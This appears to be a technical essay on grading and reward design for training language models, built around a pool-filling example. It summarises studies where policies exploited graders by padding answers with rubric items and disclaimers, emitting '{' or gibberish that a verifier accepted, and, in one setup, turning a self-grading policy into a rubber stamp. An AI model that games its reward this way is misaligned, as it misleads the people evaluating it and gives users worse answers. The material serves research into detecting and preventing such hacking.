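Both answers contain one step that deserves credit, so the average difference between their marks measures how many points the bluff adds. If the differences have a standard deviation of one point, about 60 such pairs are enough to estimate that average to within a quarter of a point.

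### What to delegate, and to which marking scheme

A capable model can take over comparing final results that are worded unexpectedly, and probably checking for specific intermediate results. It is much less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is. In the experimental part of Pathak and colleagues' exams, exact agreement was 56% for broad parts that combined several judgments, and 77% when the model marked components such as the table, the graph and the uncertainty separately. Exact agreement is easier on smaller items because they have fewer possible marks, but smaller items also require less judgment.

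A scheme for the steps of the pool problem might look like this.

| What the response contains | Marks |
|---|---|
| Uses the net rate of 3 cubic metres an hour | 1 |
| Gets 20 hours from that rate | 1 |
| Multiplies the stated hours by 2 kilowatts | 1 |
| Gets the right cost for the stated hours | 1 |
| Only restates the data, names a formula or announces a plan | 0 |
| Gives a time that no calculation supports | No marks for energy or cost |

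The sound solution earns 4, the response with the slip earns 3, and "20 hours, €6" earns 2. The lucky guess earns nothing for its steps because its 20 isn't derived from anything. The last line also blocks "0 hours, €0", which a simple rule for carrying errors forward would accept.

If intermediate marks remain unreliable, the designer can use fewer of them. GPT-5.5 put 80% to 87% of exam parts in the correct band out of three, so a reward with a single intermediate value would avoid most of its errors. However, that reward couldn't distinguish between responses within the middle band.

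Another option is to use the partial mark only when the grader is confident, and the right-or-wrong reward otherwise. In the final Olympiad selection, GPT-5.5 graded 1,724 of 1,898 parts with confidence and without flagging them for human review. Its marks were still off by more than a point on 87 of those parts (5%).

### How many responses experts should mark

The number of human marks needed depends on how much the grader's errors vary. If their standard deviation is $s$, then $n$ independent human-marked responses give the average bias to within about $\pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$ at 95% confidence. Many papers report the root mean squared error (RMSE), from which

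$$s^2 = \text{RMSE}^2 - \text{bias}^2.$$

Gemini 3 Pro had an RMSE of 2.50 and a bias of 1.35 on the damaged proofs, so $s$ is about 2.1 points. $s$ is roughly 1.3 points for o3 on ProofBench with all the marking material.

| Standard deviation of the grader's errors | Responses for ±0.5 points | Responses for ±0.25 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points | 26 | 104 |
| 2.1 points | 68 | 272 |

A grader that gives bad work too many points and good work too few can have an average bias of zero, so it is better to sort the responses by the grader's own mark, for instance into 0–1, 2–5 and 6–7, and sample each band separately. Estimating the bias in every band to within ±0.5 points takes about 200 responses, assuming the larger standard deviation.

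The responses should also come from many different questions. Errors on one question are often in the same direction because all its responses share a marking scheme. If the correlation between those errors is 0.3, eight responses to one question give the designer only as much information as 2.6 independent ones.

For GRPO, it also makes sense to test directly how the grader ranks responses, by asking experts which of two responses to the same question is better. If the grader agrees with them about three quarters of the time, 72 pairs from different questions are enough to estimate the agreement rate to within ten percentage points.

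The experts need to agree with each other first. In *Fine-tuning ChatGPT for Automatic Scoring of Written Scientific Explanations in Chinese* (2025), raters whose kappa was below 0.8 discussed their differences and marked another 50 answers, repeating this until they passed that level. They then marked the rest independently.

These estimates hold only for the kind of response that the experts marked. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system for solving olympiad problems with existing models. Experts marked some of the system's proofs without seeing the automatic marks. The paper recommends treating a gap between the expert and automatic marks as a possible sign that the system has adapted its proofs to the grader, which can happen even without training. A policy's responses change far more during training, so experts will have to mark new samples as training proceeds.

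## Training a model against a grader that gives partial credit

When a policy trains against a grader, each update favours the responses the grader scored highest, including those it scored too high. A grading error that is small and harmless in an evaluation can therefore become the main thing the policy learns.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Many questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no reference answer that a script could compare with a response. Developers who train on them usually write a rubric for each question, or have a language model write it, and a grader decides which criteria a response meets. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

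$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the grader considers it met and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the pool's owner asks, "My pool is empty. If I start the pump at 10 in the evening, will it be full by 8 in the morning?" The pool gains a net 3 cubic metres an hour, so by 8 it will hold only 30 of its 60 cubic metres. One response is "No, it will be about half full." Another is "Yes, although the leak will slow it down a little. Put dye in the water to find the leak, seal it with putty, and don't leave an electric pump unattended."

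| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the pool will not be full by 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mentions that the leak slows the filling | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Explains how to find or repair the leak | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Warns against leaving the pump unattended | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward | | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The long answer is wrong about the only thing the owner asked, yet it scores 50% higher than the short one. Giving the first criterion more weight would fix this only if that weight exceeded all the others combined, which is hard to arrange in a rubric with dozens of criteria.

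The grader made no mistake here. A careless grader might also read "the leak will slow it down" as a warning that the pool won't be full by 8, and give the long answer full marks.

### Credit that stricter graders refuse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on either about 12,500 medical questions or about 19,800 science questions. In each field, they trained one copy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same responses against the same rubrics, but training did not use the panel's marks. On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B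 agreed on 92% of criteria in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit. The table shows the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

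With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The same thing happened on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain. The rate at which policies exploited GPT-4o-mini rose similarly at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

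The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the grader accepted part of a compound criterion, such as two symptoms where the criterion required three. In 35%, it credited something the response left unstated, such as the required reason for a recommendation. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Both graders made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Limiting each criterion to one explicit statement would presumably prevent some of the mistakes in the first group.

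Some of the 15–28% may be the panel's own errors, since its members were about as accurate as GPT-OSS-120B when compared with human experts' labels, although requiring all three to reject a criterion makes that less likely. GPT-4o-mini was only four to six points less accurate than GPT-OSS-120B on the same labels, yet it performed far worse in training. Each setting had a single training run. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid doubt about whether the reference is correct by putting known biases into a grader, so that they can see when a policy starts to exploit those biases.

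Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, and the two reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. On medical questions, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric. No checkpoint trained with GPT-4o-mini scored above 0.38 without the rubric, so training mainly had to teach the model which criteria to expect.

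### When the rubric prefers the worse answer

The second failure remained even with the stronger grader. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% without it. On a 1-to-7 scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

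The rubrics made this more likely because about 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a layout feature, while less than 9% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A stronger grader reduces the loss of quality but doesn't eliminate it. By one panel member's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

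*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. It measures coverage, the share of HealthBench's own criteria met, and appropriateness, a score on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. The physicians' criteria cover, for instance, whether an emergency referral is clear or hard to find in the text. The figures are for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions.

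| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When told "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted sum wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Edits to the untrained model's answers pointed to the incentive before training. Adding a mention of a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

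If criteria are grouped so that an answer must meet all of them to earn credit, meeting one easy criterion alone earns nothing. Suppose the pool rubric groups its first two criteria. A correct answer that also mentions the leak gets 0.6, and the long wrong answer falls from 0.6 to 0.4. But the bare answer "No, it will be about half full" falls from 0.4 to 0, so the designer has to choose the groups carefully. Asking the grader for one overall score after it has read the whole list is much simpler. In medicine, this did about as well as the best grouping, but in science, where the criteria asked for actual derivations, it recovered little.

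None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The grouped reward still adds up the scores from its groups, and the model trained with it wrote responses three times as long as the untrained model's.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the summed score but ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no trick earns credit every time. All responses in a group are graded on the same criteria. For an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, the score from a stronger grader fell 21.5 points from its peak in ordinary training and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Stopping ordinary training at its peak of 67.5 would have worked better than either full run, since the dropout run averaged 57.4 over the last 200 steps. But finding that peak requires an independent grader.

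### Verifiers that improve on tests and fail in training

Even a grader that only marks answers right or wrong can fail when a model is trained against it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied outcome verifiers for mathematics in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. When a rule-based verifier accepted an answer, the answer was correct over 99% of the time. But these verifiers also rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, usually because of how they were written. "1,200 minutes and €12" would probably be rejected on the pool problem. The verifiers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because only those models solve the problems with complicated answers.

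Huang and colleagues then had a 1.5-billion-parameter model recheck answers the rules rejected. A policy trained this way averaged 58.3% on six problem sets, compared with 55.1% for one trained with the rules alone. Those scores also came from rules, and when GPT-4o marked the tests instead, the gain shrank from about three points to two (60.4% against 58.4%).

Next, they fine-tuned the small model to verify answers. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But it did worse when used to give rewards in training. After about 450 iterations, the reward surged and no longer matched GPT-4o's marks, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

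If a verifier rejects a correct answer such as "1,200 minutes", the policy loses one reward. Wrongly accepting "{" is far worse because the policy can write it in answer to every question. Average accuracy treats the two errors alike, so it is a poor guide to how reliable a verifier will be in training. Huang and colleagues attacked verifiers with prepared tricks and found that fine-tuning their own verifier had raised the success rate of misleading opening phrases from 22% to 35%. The most resistant verifiers, from the xVerify family, gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and the main tricks fooled them about 1% of the time or less.

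### Ranking responses within a verifier's classes

If rules rarely accept wrong answers and learned graders can distinguish among the rest, it makes sense to let the rules decide first. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, call their version HERO. A reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, ranks the accepted responses among themselves and the rejected ones among themselves. If $u$ runs from 0 for the lowest score in a class to 1 for the highest, the reward is

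$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the rules reject the answer} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta u & \text{if they accept it.} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, rejected responses score between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted ones score between 0.9 and 1.1. As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, no rejected response can outrank an accepted one. Among the seven responses about the pool, the formula in *w* could then rank above "I don't know" but not above the lucky guess.

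A 4-billion-parameter model trained with HERO scored 66.3 on problems whose answers are hard for rules to check, compared with 57.1 when trained with the rules alone and 54.6 when trained with the reward model alone. A language model graded these tests because rules could not grade them.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation weakens HERO's limits on the reward model, just as it weakens a cap on partial credit. When the rules reject all eight responses, the policy then trains on the reward model alone, at full strength. HERO's scaling always stretches the scores to fill the whole range, so the best of eight nonsensical answers gets +0.1 however bad it is. HERO gives up to twice the normal weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely, but the same division would cancel that weight because all responses to a question share it. HERO also needs reference answers, so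 it can't help with questions that have none.

### Checklists and models that grade themselves

A checklist is a rubric of simple yes-or-no requirements taken from the request itself. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a language model write checklists for about 56,000 prompts, then rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for the share of items that a grader judged it had met. They tested the model on IFEval, which uses exact rules to check whether a model followed instructions. Its score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader and to 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. Training on the exact rules instead gave 88.9%. The IFEval scores are better evidence than rubric scores because they don't depend on a learned grader.

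Averaging a grader's judgments of separate requirements reduces noise, but it also introduces error by giving incomplete responses partial credit. When GPT-OSS-20B judged responses as a whole, it passed only 47.7% of the fully correct ones and rejected 66.2% of the others. When it judged each requirement separately, it passed 87.3% of the requirements that a response met and rejected 71.7% of those it missed. If its errors on different requirements are independent, a checklist of five requirements gives the following average squared errors, measured against a target of 1 for a complete response and 0 for any other.

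| Requirements met | Checklist | One verdict on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| One of five | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Four of five | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The checklist recognizes complete responses much better but handles near misses worse, giving them about 0.75 on average. In training, checklists beat whole-response verdicts by 3.4 points with GPT-OSS-20B but trailed by 0.6 with GPT-OSS-120B, so they seem to be more useful with the smaller grader. The 47.7% figure may also be too harsh, because the rules check only form, while a grader reading the whole response may reject it for its content.

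Checklist quality also mattered. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, the trained model reached 75.1% after 200 steps with checklists written by the untrained policy, 82.4% with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true requirements.

Letting the policy grade itself would take fewer resources, but when Dash and colleagues tried this without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They illustrate the problem with a request for two books that has five requirements, one of which is to name the authors. A response that omits only the authors should earn 0.8. The policy can raise that to 1 by adding the authors, or by becoming a grader that outputs "yes" when they are missing. Both changes come from updates to the same parameters. A frozen copy of the starting model also proved useless as a grader, but the policy's score stayed level at 73.8%. This suggests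 that the shared parameters caused the collapse, and not just weak grading.

The safeguards were training on labelled grading examples and on the policy's own recent responses, taking several votes on each item, and penalizing "yes" votes on responses that failed overall. The best combination reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Self-grading is therefore possible, but it still needed labelled examples, and its gains were much smaller than those from a separate grader, although the runs with a separate grader were longer.

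### Showing the grader a source that the policy can't see

A grader with no more information than the policy may make the same factual errors. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) gave the grader, but not the policy, the passage each question was based on. The questions came from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, and each question had five to ten weighted criteria. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the rubrics once, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B applied them throughout training.

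They also give a formula for how far separate criteria average out a grader's random errors. The noise in the total is as small as if there were

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j w_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

equally weighted criteria. For the pool rubric this is 100/28, or about 3.6 instead of 4. The averaging works only for independent errors. If fluent writing impresses the grader on every criterion at once, more criteria don't help.

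The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model earned 71.7% of the available points on new questions. This is a rubric score, and scores of that kind rose in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs while quality fell. The model's improvement over the untrained version on four separate reasoning benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, is more convincing, but it doesn't show how much the hidden passage contributed. A passage lets a grader catch claims that contradict the source, but it helps less with false claims about matters the source doesn't cover.

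### Penalties and vetoes

The pool rubric has no criterion against giving a wrong time. A designer could add one with a negative weight, but a long enough answer can make up the lost points on other criteria. *CARE* (2026) prevents this with a veto, which multiplies the ordinary reward by 0 if the response violates any criterion from a special set, and by 1 otherwise. With a veto on false claims about when the pool will be full, the long answer gets 0 and the short one keeps its 0.4.

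A veto also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a rubric has five vetoes and the grader wrongly triggers each of them 5% of the time, 23% of sound responses lose all credit. So vetoes suit a few serious and easily recognized faults. There is little direct evidence that vetoes help. In the medical experiment above, removing the conditions that void a group lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, which is within the variation between runs.

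Some faults are hard to rule out in advance. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes graders that give high marks for empty assurances, generic safety advice or defensive qualifications when the required content is entirely missing. This makes it harder to reward honest doubt, because a policy could learn to hedge instead of answering. *RubricArmor* (2026) recommends repairing defects in the rubric before training, and treats measures such as dropping criteria as a supplement.

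### Training the grader to justify its marks

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the grader along with the policy. They had experts mark proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatal flaws. They then trained the grader to list a proof's problems before giving a mark, with a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between its mark and the experts'.

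The grader could still earn its reward by giving the right mark while inventing the problems that supposedly justified it. A second model therefore checked whether the listed problems existed and explained the mark, and the grader's reward was multiplied by the result of this check. The average quality of the grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its marks less accurate. But the second model also measured that quality, so the gain might partly reflect the grader adapting its criticisms to that model.

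The policy writes a proof and then assesses it. Let $s$ be the grader's mark, $s'$ the policy's own mark, and $m$ the quality of its self-assessment. Leaving out format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m.$$

A fatally flawed proof earns up to 0.24 if the policy's self-assessment identifies the flaw, and nothing if it claims full marks. A complete proof correctly assessed as complete earns up to 1, so the policy has no incentive to fail on purpose. But the reward does not encourage the policy to report its uncertainty accurately. If the policy assigns its proof a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed, it maximizes its expected reward by claiming full marks, because the absolute gap between the claimed and actual scores isn't a proper scoring rule. The self-assessment is therefore more useful for finding errors to repair than as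 a statement of confidence.

As the policy improved, Shao and colleagues retrained the grader on its new proofs. They had each proof graded many times, then ran further checks to confirm or dismiss the reported faults. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labels entirely. With a lot of computation per problem, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Human experts marked those proofs, so the policy had learned more than how to get high scores from its grader. The experiment doesn't show how much the second model contributed, and mathematics may suit this method unusually well, because a claimed error in a proof is often easier to confirm than to find.

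### Are rubric rewards worth using?

Most requests to a language model can't be checked exactly, so the alternatives to a rubric are other imperfect signals. Rubrics seem to work well when their criteria describe things a grader can find in the text. Dash and colleagues' gains held up under exact rules. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two graders that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing to the untrained model's.

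The problem was clearest in medicine, where the same two graders preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons. The training score did not reflect this. Fine-tuning the model on example responses to questions from the same collection worked better, raising appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3, while training with the best rubric reward lowered it to 36.8.

Imitation has a drawback too, which is that it tends to lower scores outside the subject being trained. In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter model trained by imitation lost 12 points on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, while one trained with the weighted-sum rubric gained about 7. Dash and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model's responses lowered their policy's MATH500 score by 4 points, while checklist training raised it by 2.

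When one false claim can outweigh everything else in an answer, it is probably best to start with imitation and then train briefly against a rubric. This second stage should use the strongest affordable grader and a single overall score, and it should end when graders who haven't seen the rubric stop preferring the newer responses. A plain checklist is a reasonable first choice for formatting, style and instructions with several separate parts.

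## Scoring answers that depend on a missing condition

When a question leaves something out, the best response may be a conditional answer. String comparison can't credit such an answer, so the verifier has to check whether the answer is right when its condition holds, using a method that depends on what is missing.

| What the question leaves open | Example about the pool | Conditional answer |
|---|---|---|
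| A figure | How much water the pool already holds | "(60 − *w*)/3 hours, where *w* is the water already in it" |
| Its meaning | Whether "the electricity cost" means per hour or in total | "€0.60 an hour, or €12 in total" |
| A fact about the world | Whether a plumber will seal the leak before the pump starts | "20 hours with the leak, 15 without it" |

### Training a model to notice the gap

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 120,000 problems that lacked a necessary premise. A language model made each problem by splitting a complete one into its conditions, mapping how the solution depended on each condition, and damaging one that the solution needed. It then rewrote the problem to make the gap easy to miss.

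One original problem describes a ten-question contest that awards 5 points for a right answer and deducts 2 for a wrong one. It asks how many questions a student with 29 points got right. The damaged version omits both point values. Other edits made a relationship vague, swapped in an unrelated variable, or narrowed a definition until it no longer covered the case. An automatic filter then discarded problems it judged to still have a definite answer. Human experts checked the filter on 556 candidates and found that about 6% of the problems it accepted as unanswerable had an answer. On those problems, the training reward would penalize a correct answer.

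A language model sorted each response to a damaged problem into one of five categories, each with a fixed reward. The test scored the same categories from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour | Training reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | 1.0 | 100 |
| Gives a formula in the unknown | 0.6 | 75 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 | 25 |
| Silently invents the premise | −1.0 | 0 |

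About 30% of the training problems were damaged and the rest were complete. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on 274 new damaged problems and three sets of ordinary mathematics problems.

| Training | Damaged problems | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 8.7 | 93.9% | 93.4% | 64.6% |
| Also rewards "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% | 92.4% | 63.3% |
| Also rewards the five behaviours | 51.7 | 91.5% | 92.6% | 64.2% |

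Accuracy on ordinary problems fell only slightly, but the size of the drop depended on the share of damaged problems. In shorter runs, increasing that share from 30% to 50% raised the score on damaged problems from 43.8 to 53.2, but lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 82.1% on GSM8K and from 60.8% to 52.6% on AIME.

A score of 51.7 is only slightly better than the 50 a model would get by declining every damaged problem. The three-point lead over "I don't know" training is also weak evidence, because the test rewards the same categories in the same order as the training did. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and call for independent scoring. The increase from 8.7 is more convincing, because almost any sensible scale would rank invented premises last.

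A more serious problem is that the reward depends only on the category. Human annotators agreed with the judge's categories on 95% to 98% of sampled responses, but a response can belong to the right category and still be wrong. For example, the incorrect formula (60 + *w*)/3 would earn 0.6, the same as the correct formula (60 − *w*)/3.

### Checking a formula by substitution

A verifier can check such a formula by substituting numbers into it. This substitution test is a new proposal that no experiments have tested yet. It needs a short program that solves the complete problem for any value of the missing premise. Tong and colleagues' method would make such programs fairly easy to write, because it starts from a complete problem and records what it removed.

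The model defines the unknown and its unit, then gives an expression for each result. For the pool, it might write "*w*: cubic metres already in the pool; hours: (60 − *w*)/3; cost: 0.20 × (60 − *w*)". The verifier then draws several values of *w*, puts each into the expressions and the reference program, and compares the results. Here are the hours for three values.

| Answer | *w* = 0 | *w* = 15 | *w* = 33 | Passes |
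|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 20 | 15 | 9 | |
| (60 − *w*)/3 | 20 | 15 | 9 | Yes |
| 20 − *w*/3 | 20 | 15 | 9 | Yes |
| 20 − *w* | 20 | 5 | −13 | No |
| (60 + *w*)/3 | 20 | 25 | 31 | No |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | No |

Three wrong answers agree with the reference at *w* = 0, so testing one convenient value is not enough. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ in one unknown agree at no more than $d$ values, so three distinct values are enough to distinguish any two polynomials of degree two or less. The values should be random so that the policy can't learn to fit them.

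The test also works with several unknowns. If the contest gives $a$ points for a right answer and deducts $b$ for a wrong one, the student got $(29+10b)/(a+b)$ answers right. With the original values, $a=5$ and $b=2$, this gives 7.

Some values should test the limits of the formula. Suppose the problem omits the leak's rate $L$ instead of the water already in the pool. A careful answer would give the filling time as $60/(4-L)$ hours and say that this holds only for leaks below 4 cubic metres an hour. An answer that gives only the formula fails at $L = 5$, where the formula gives −60 hours but the pool never fills.

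The hardest part to automate is matching the unknowns. One response may use *w* for the water in the pool, and another may use it for the space left. A language model could compare the definitions, which is much easier than grading a solution. The test also doesn't work when no number can fill the gap. For example, one of Tong and colleagues' puzzles asks who sits in the middle of a row but leaves out most of the seating order. The verifier could instead try several complete seating orders, but for a puzzle like this it may be more useful to ask for the missing order.

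### Does a stated assumption deserve a penalty?

One damaged problem defines [*n*] as the sum of the factors of *n*, but only for *n* below 10, and then asks for 11. A model might respond, "Assuming the definition also holds above 10, the answer is 28." Most people would probably prefer this conditional answer to "I don't know", but it would earn −0.3 under the five-category reward, while "I don't know" would earn 0.3.

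The category is also hard to apply consistently. "Assuming the pool is empty, 20 hours" means the same as "If the pool is empty, 20 hours". If the judge counts one as an assumption and the other as a conditional answer, their rewards differ by 0.9.

A better way to score both comes from Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who analysed conditional statements as bets in the 1930s. As *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) explains, someone who bets on "if A, then B" pays a price $x$. The bet returns 1 if A and B are both true, and 0 if A is true and B is false. If A is false, the bet is off and the bettor gets $x$ back.

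A reward can follow the same rule. At each value of the missing premise, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $\lambda$, and an answer that makes no claim about that value earns 0, the same as a blank. Suppose 70% of the people who ask have an empty pool, and the verifier draws *w* = 0 with the same frequency.

| Response | Average reward, $\lambda = 1$ | Average reward, $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
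| Formula in *w* | 1 | 1 |
| "Assuming the pool is empty, 20 hours and €12" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "20 hours and €12" | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

An answer that states an assumption then scores higher the more often that assumption holds. In the contest problem, assumed point values would rarely match the true ones, so an answer based on them would score little more than a blank. An extra penalty makes sense only if users tend to overlook the assumption, which could easily happen when an agent passes the number 20 to another program without the rest of the sentence.

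### Bets on unknown facts

The same rule covers facts that the model can't know yet. If condition A has probability $P(A)$ and the answer has probability $p$ of being right when A holds, the average reward is

$$P(A)\,\bigl[\,p - \lambda(1-p)\,\bigr].$$

This is positive only if $p$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the same threshold as for an unconditional answer. The condition changes only the size of the expected gain or loss.

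Suppose a plumber has a 30% chance of sealing the leak before the pump starts, and the model assigns 95% probability to its time in either case. With $\lambda = 3$, a bare "20 hours" is right 66.5% of the time and scores −0.34 on average. "If the leak is still there, 20 hours" averages 0.7 × 0.8 = +0.56. Adding "and 15 hours if the plumber has sealed it" raises the average to +0.80, so covering both possibilities earns the highest reward. The verifier needs a record of whether the plumber sealed the leak, so this works best with past events or forecasts whose outcomes it can look up.

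*Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) assigns a bet whose condition fails a value equal to the bettor's own probability for the claim. In a bet, this only refunds what the bettor paid at the start. A model in training stakes nothing, so refunding its stated confidence would give a reward of 1 to "If the pool is on the moon, 20 hours, and I am 100% sure". The reward should instead be the bet's net result, which is 0 when the condition fails.

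Calibration needs a similar adjustment. *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (2022) defines the probability of a conditional using only the cases in which it is true or false. By that definition, 90% confidence is accurate if the answer is right in nine out of ten cases where the condition held. The verifier can leave the other cases out of the confidence score.

### One answer for each reading

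If a question is ambiguous, the model can list its possible readings with an answer to each. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this, with at most five readings per question. They used one reward for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference answers found}}{\text{all reference answers}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{reference answers found}}{\text{answers listed}}.$$

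The reward was recall on ambiguous questions and precision on clear ones. Abg-CoQA contains questions about a passage of text, and the verifier gave partial credit there for overlapping words. The answers in Ambrosia are database queries, which the verifier ran.

| Method | Abg-CoQA: every reading covered | Abg-CoQA: precision on clear questions | Ambrosia: every reading covered | Ambrosia: precision on clear questions |
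|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Imitation of reference answers | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Recall and precision rewards | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

The much larger GPT-5.4, working from instructions alone, covered every reading on only 16.0% of Ambrosia's ambiguous questions. On AmbiQT, a set of database questions the trained model had not seen in training, it covered every reading on 49.1%, compared with 9.1% for the imitation model. The trained model was weak on clear Abg-CoQA questions, where 40.7% of the answers it listed matched the reference.

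Scoring by recall alone would make this much worse. Suppose the reference answers for the pool's electricity cost are €12 and €0.60. A response that lists both has a recall of 1, and so does one that adds €6, €18 and €0.30. An extra answer can never lower recall and sometimes raises it, so the best policy is to list as many answers as the format allows. Precision removes this incentive on clear questions, where one right answer out of five scores only 0.2.

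The balance between the two rewards depends on the share of training questions that are ambiguous, $a$. Suppose a model has two candidate answers and can't tell whether a question is ambiguous. Both answers are right if it is, but otherwise only the model's first choice is right. Listing both answers earns $a + (1-a)/2$ on average, and listing only the first earns $a/2 + (1-a)$, so listing both is better when $a$ is above one half.

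Saparina and Lapata raised the share of ambiguous questions to 75% by repeating them. When they left Abg-CoQA at its natural 11%, the model covered every reading on only 15.5% of ambiguous questions, but its precision on clear ones rose to 82.1%. The calculation predicts this tradeoff. A designer who expects users to ask mostly clear questions should probably choose a share well below 75% or give precision more weight.

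Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, used one formula for both kinds of question. They first searched for valid answers that the references lacked, and found at least one for 27.6% of the training questions in MuSiQue, a set of multi-step factual questions. An ordinary verifier would mark all of those answers wrong. Their reward uses the F1 score, which combines recall and precision:

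$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{reference answers found}}{\text{answers listed} + \text{all reference answers}}.$$

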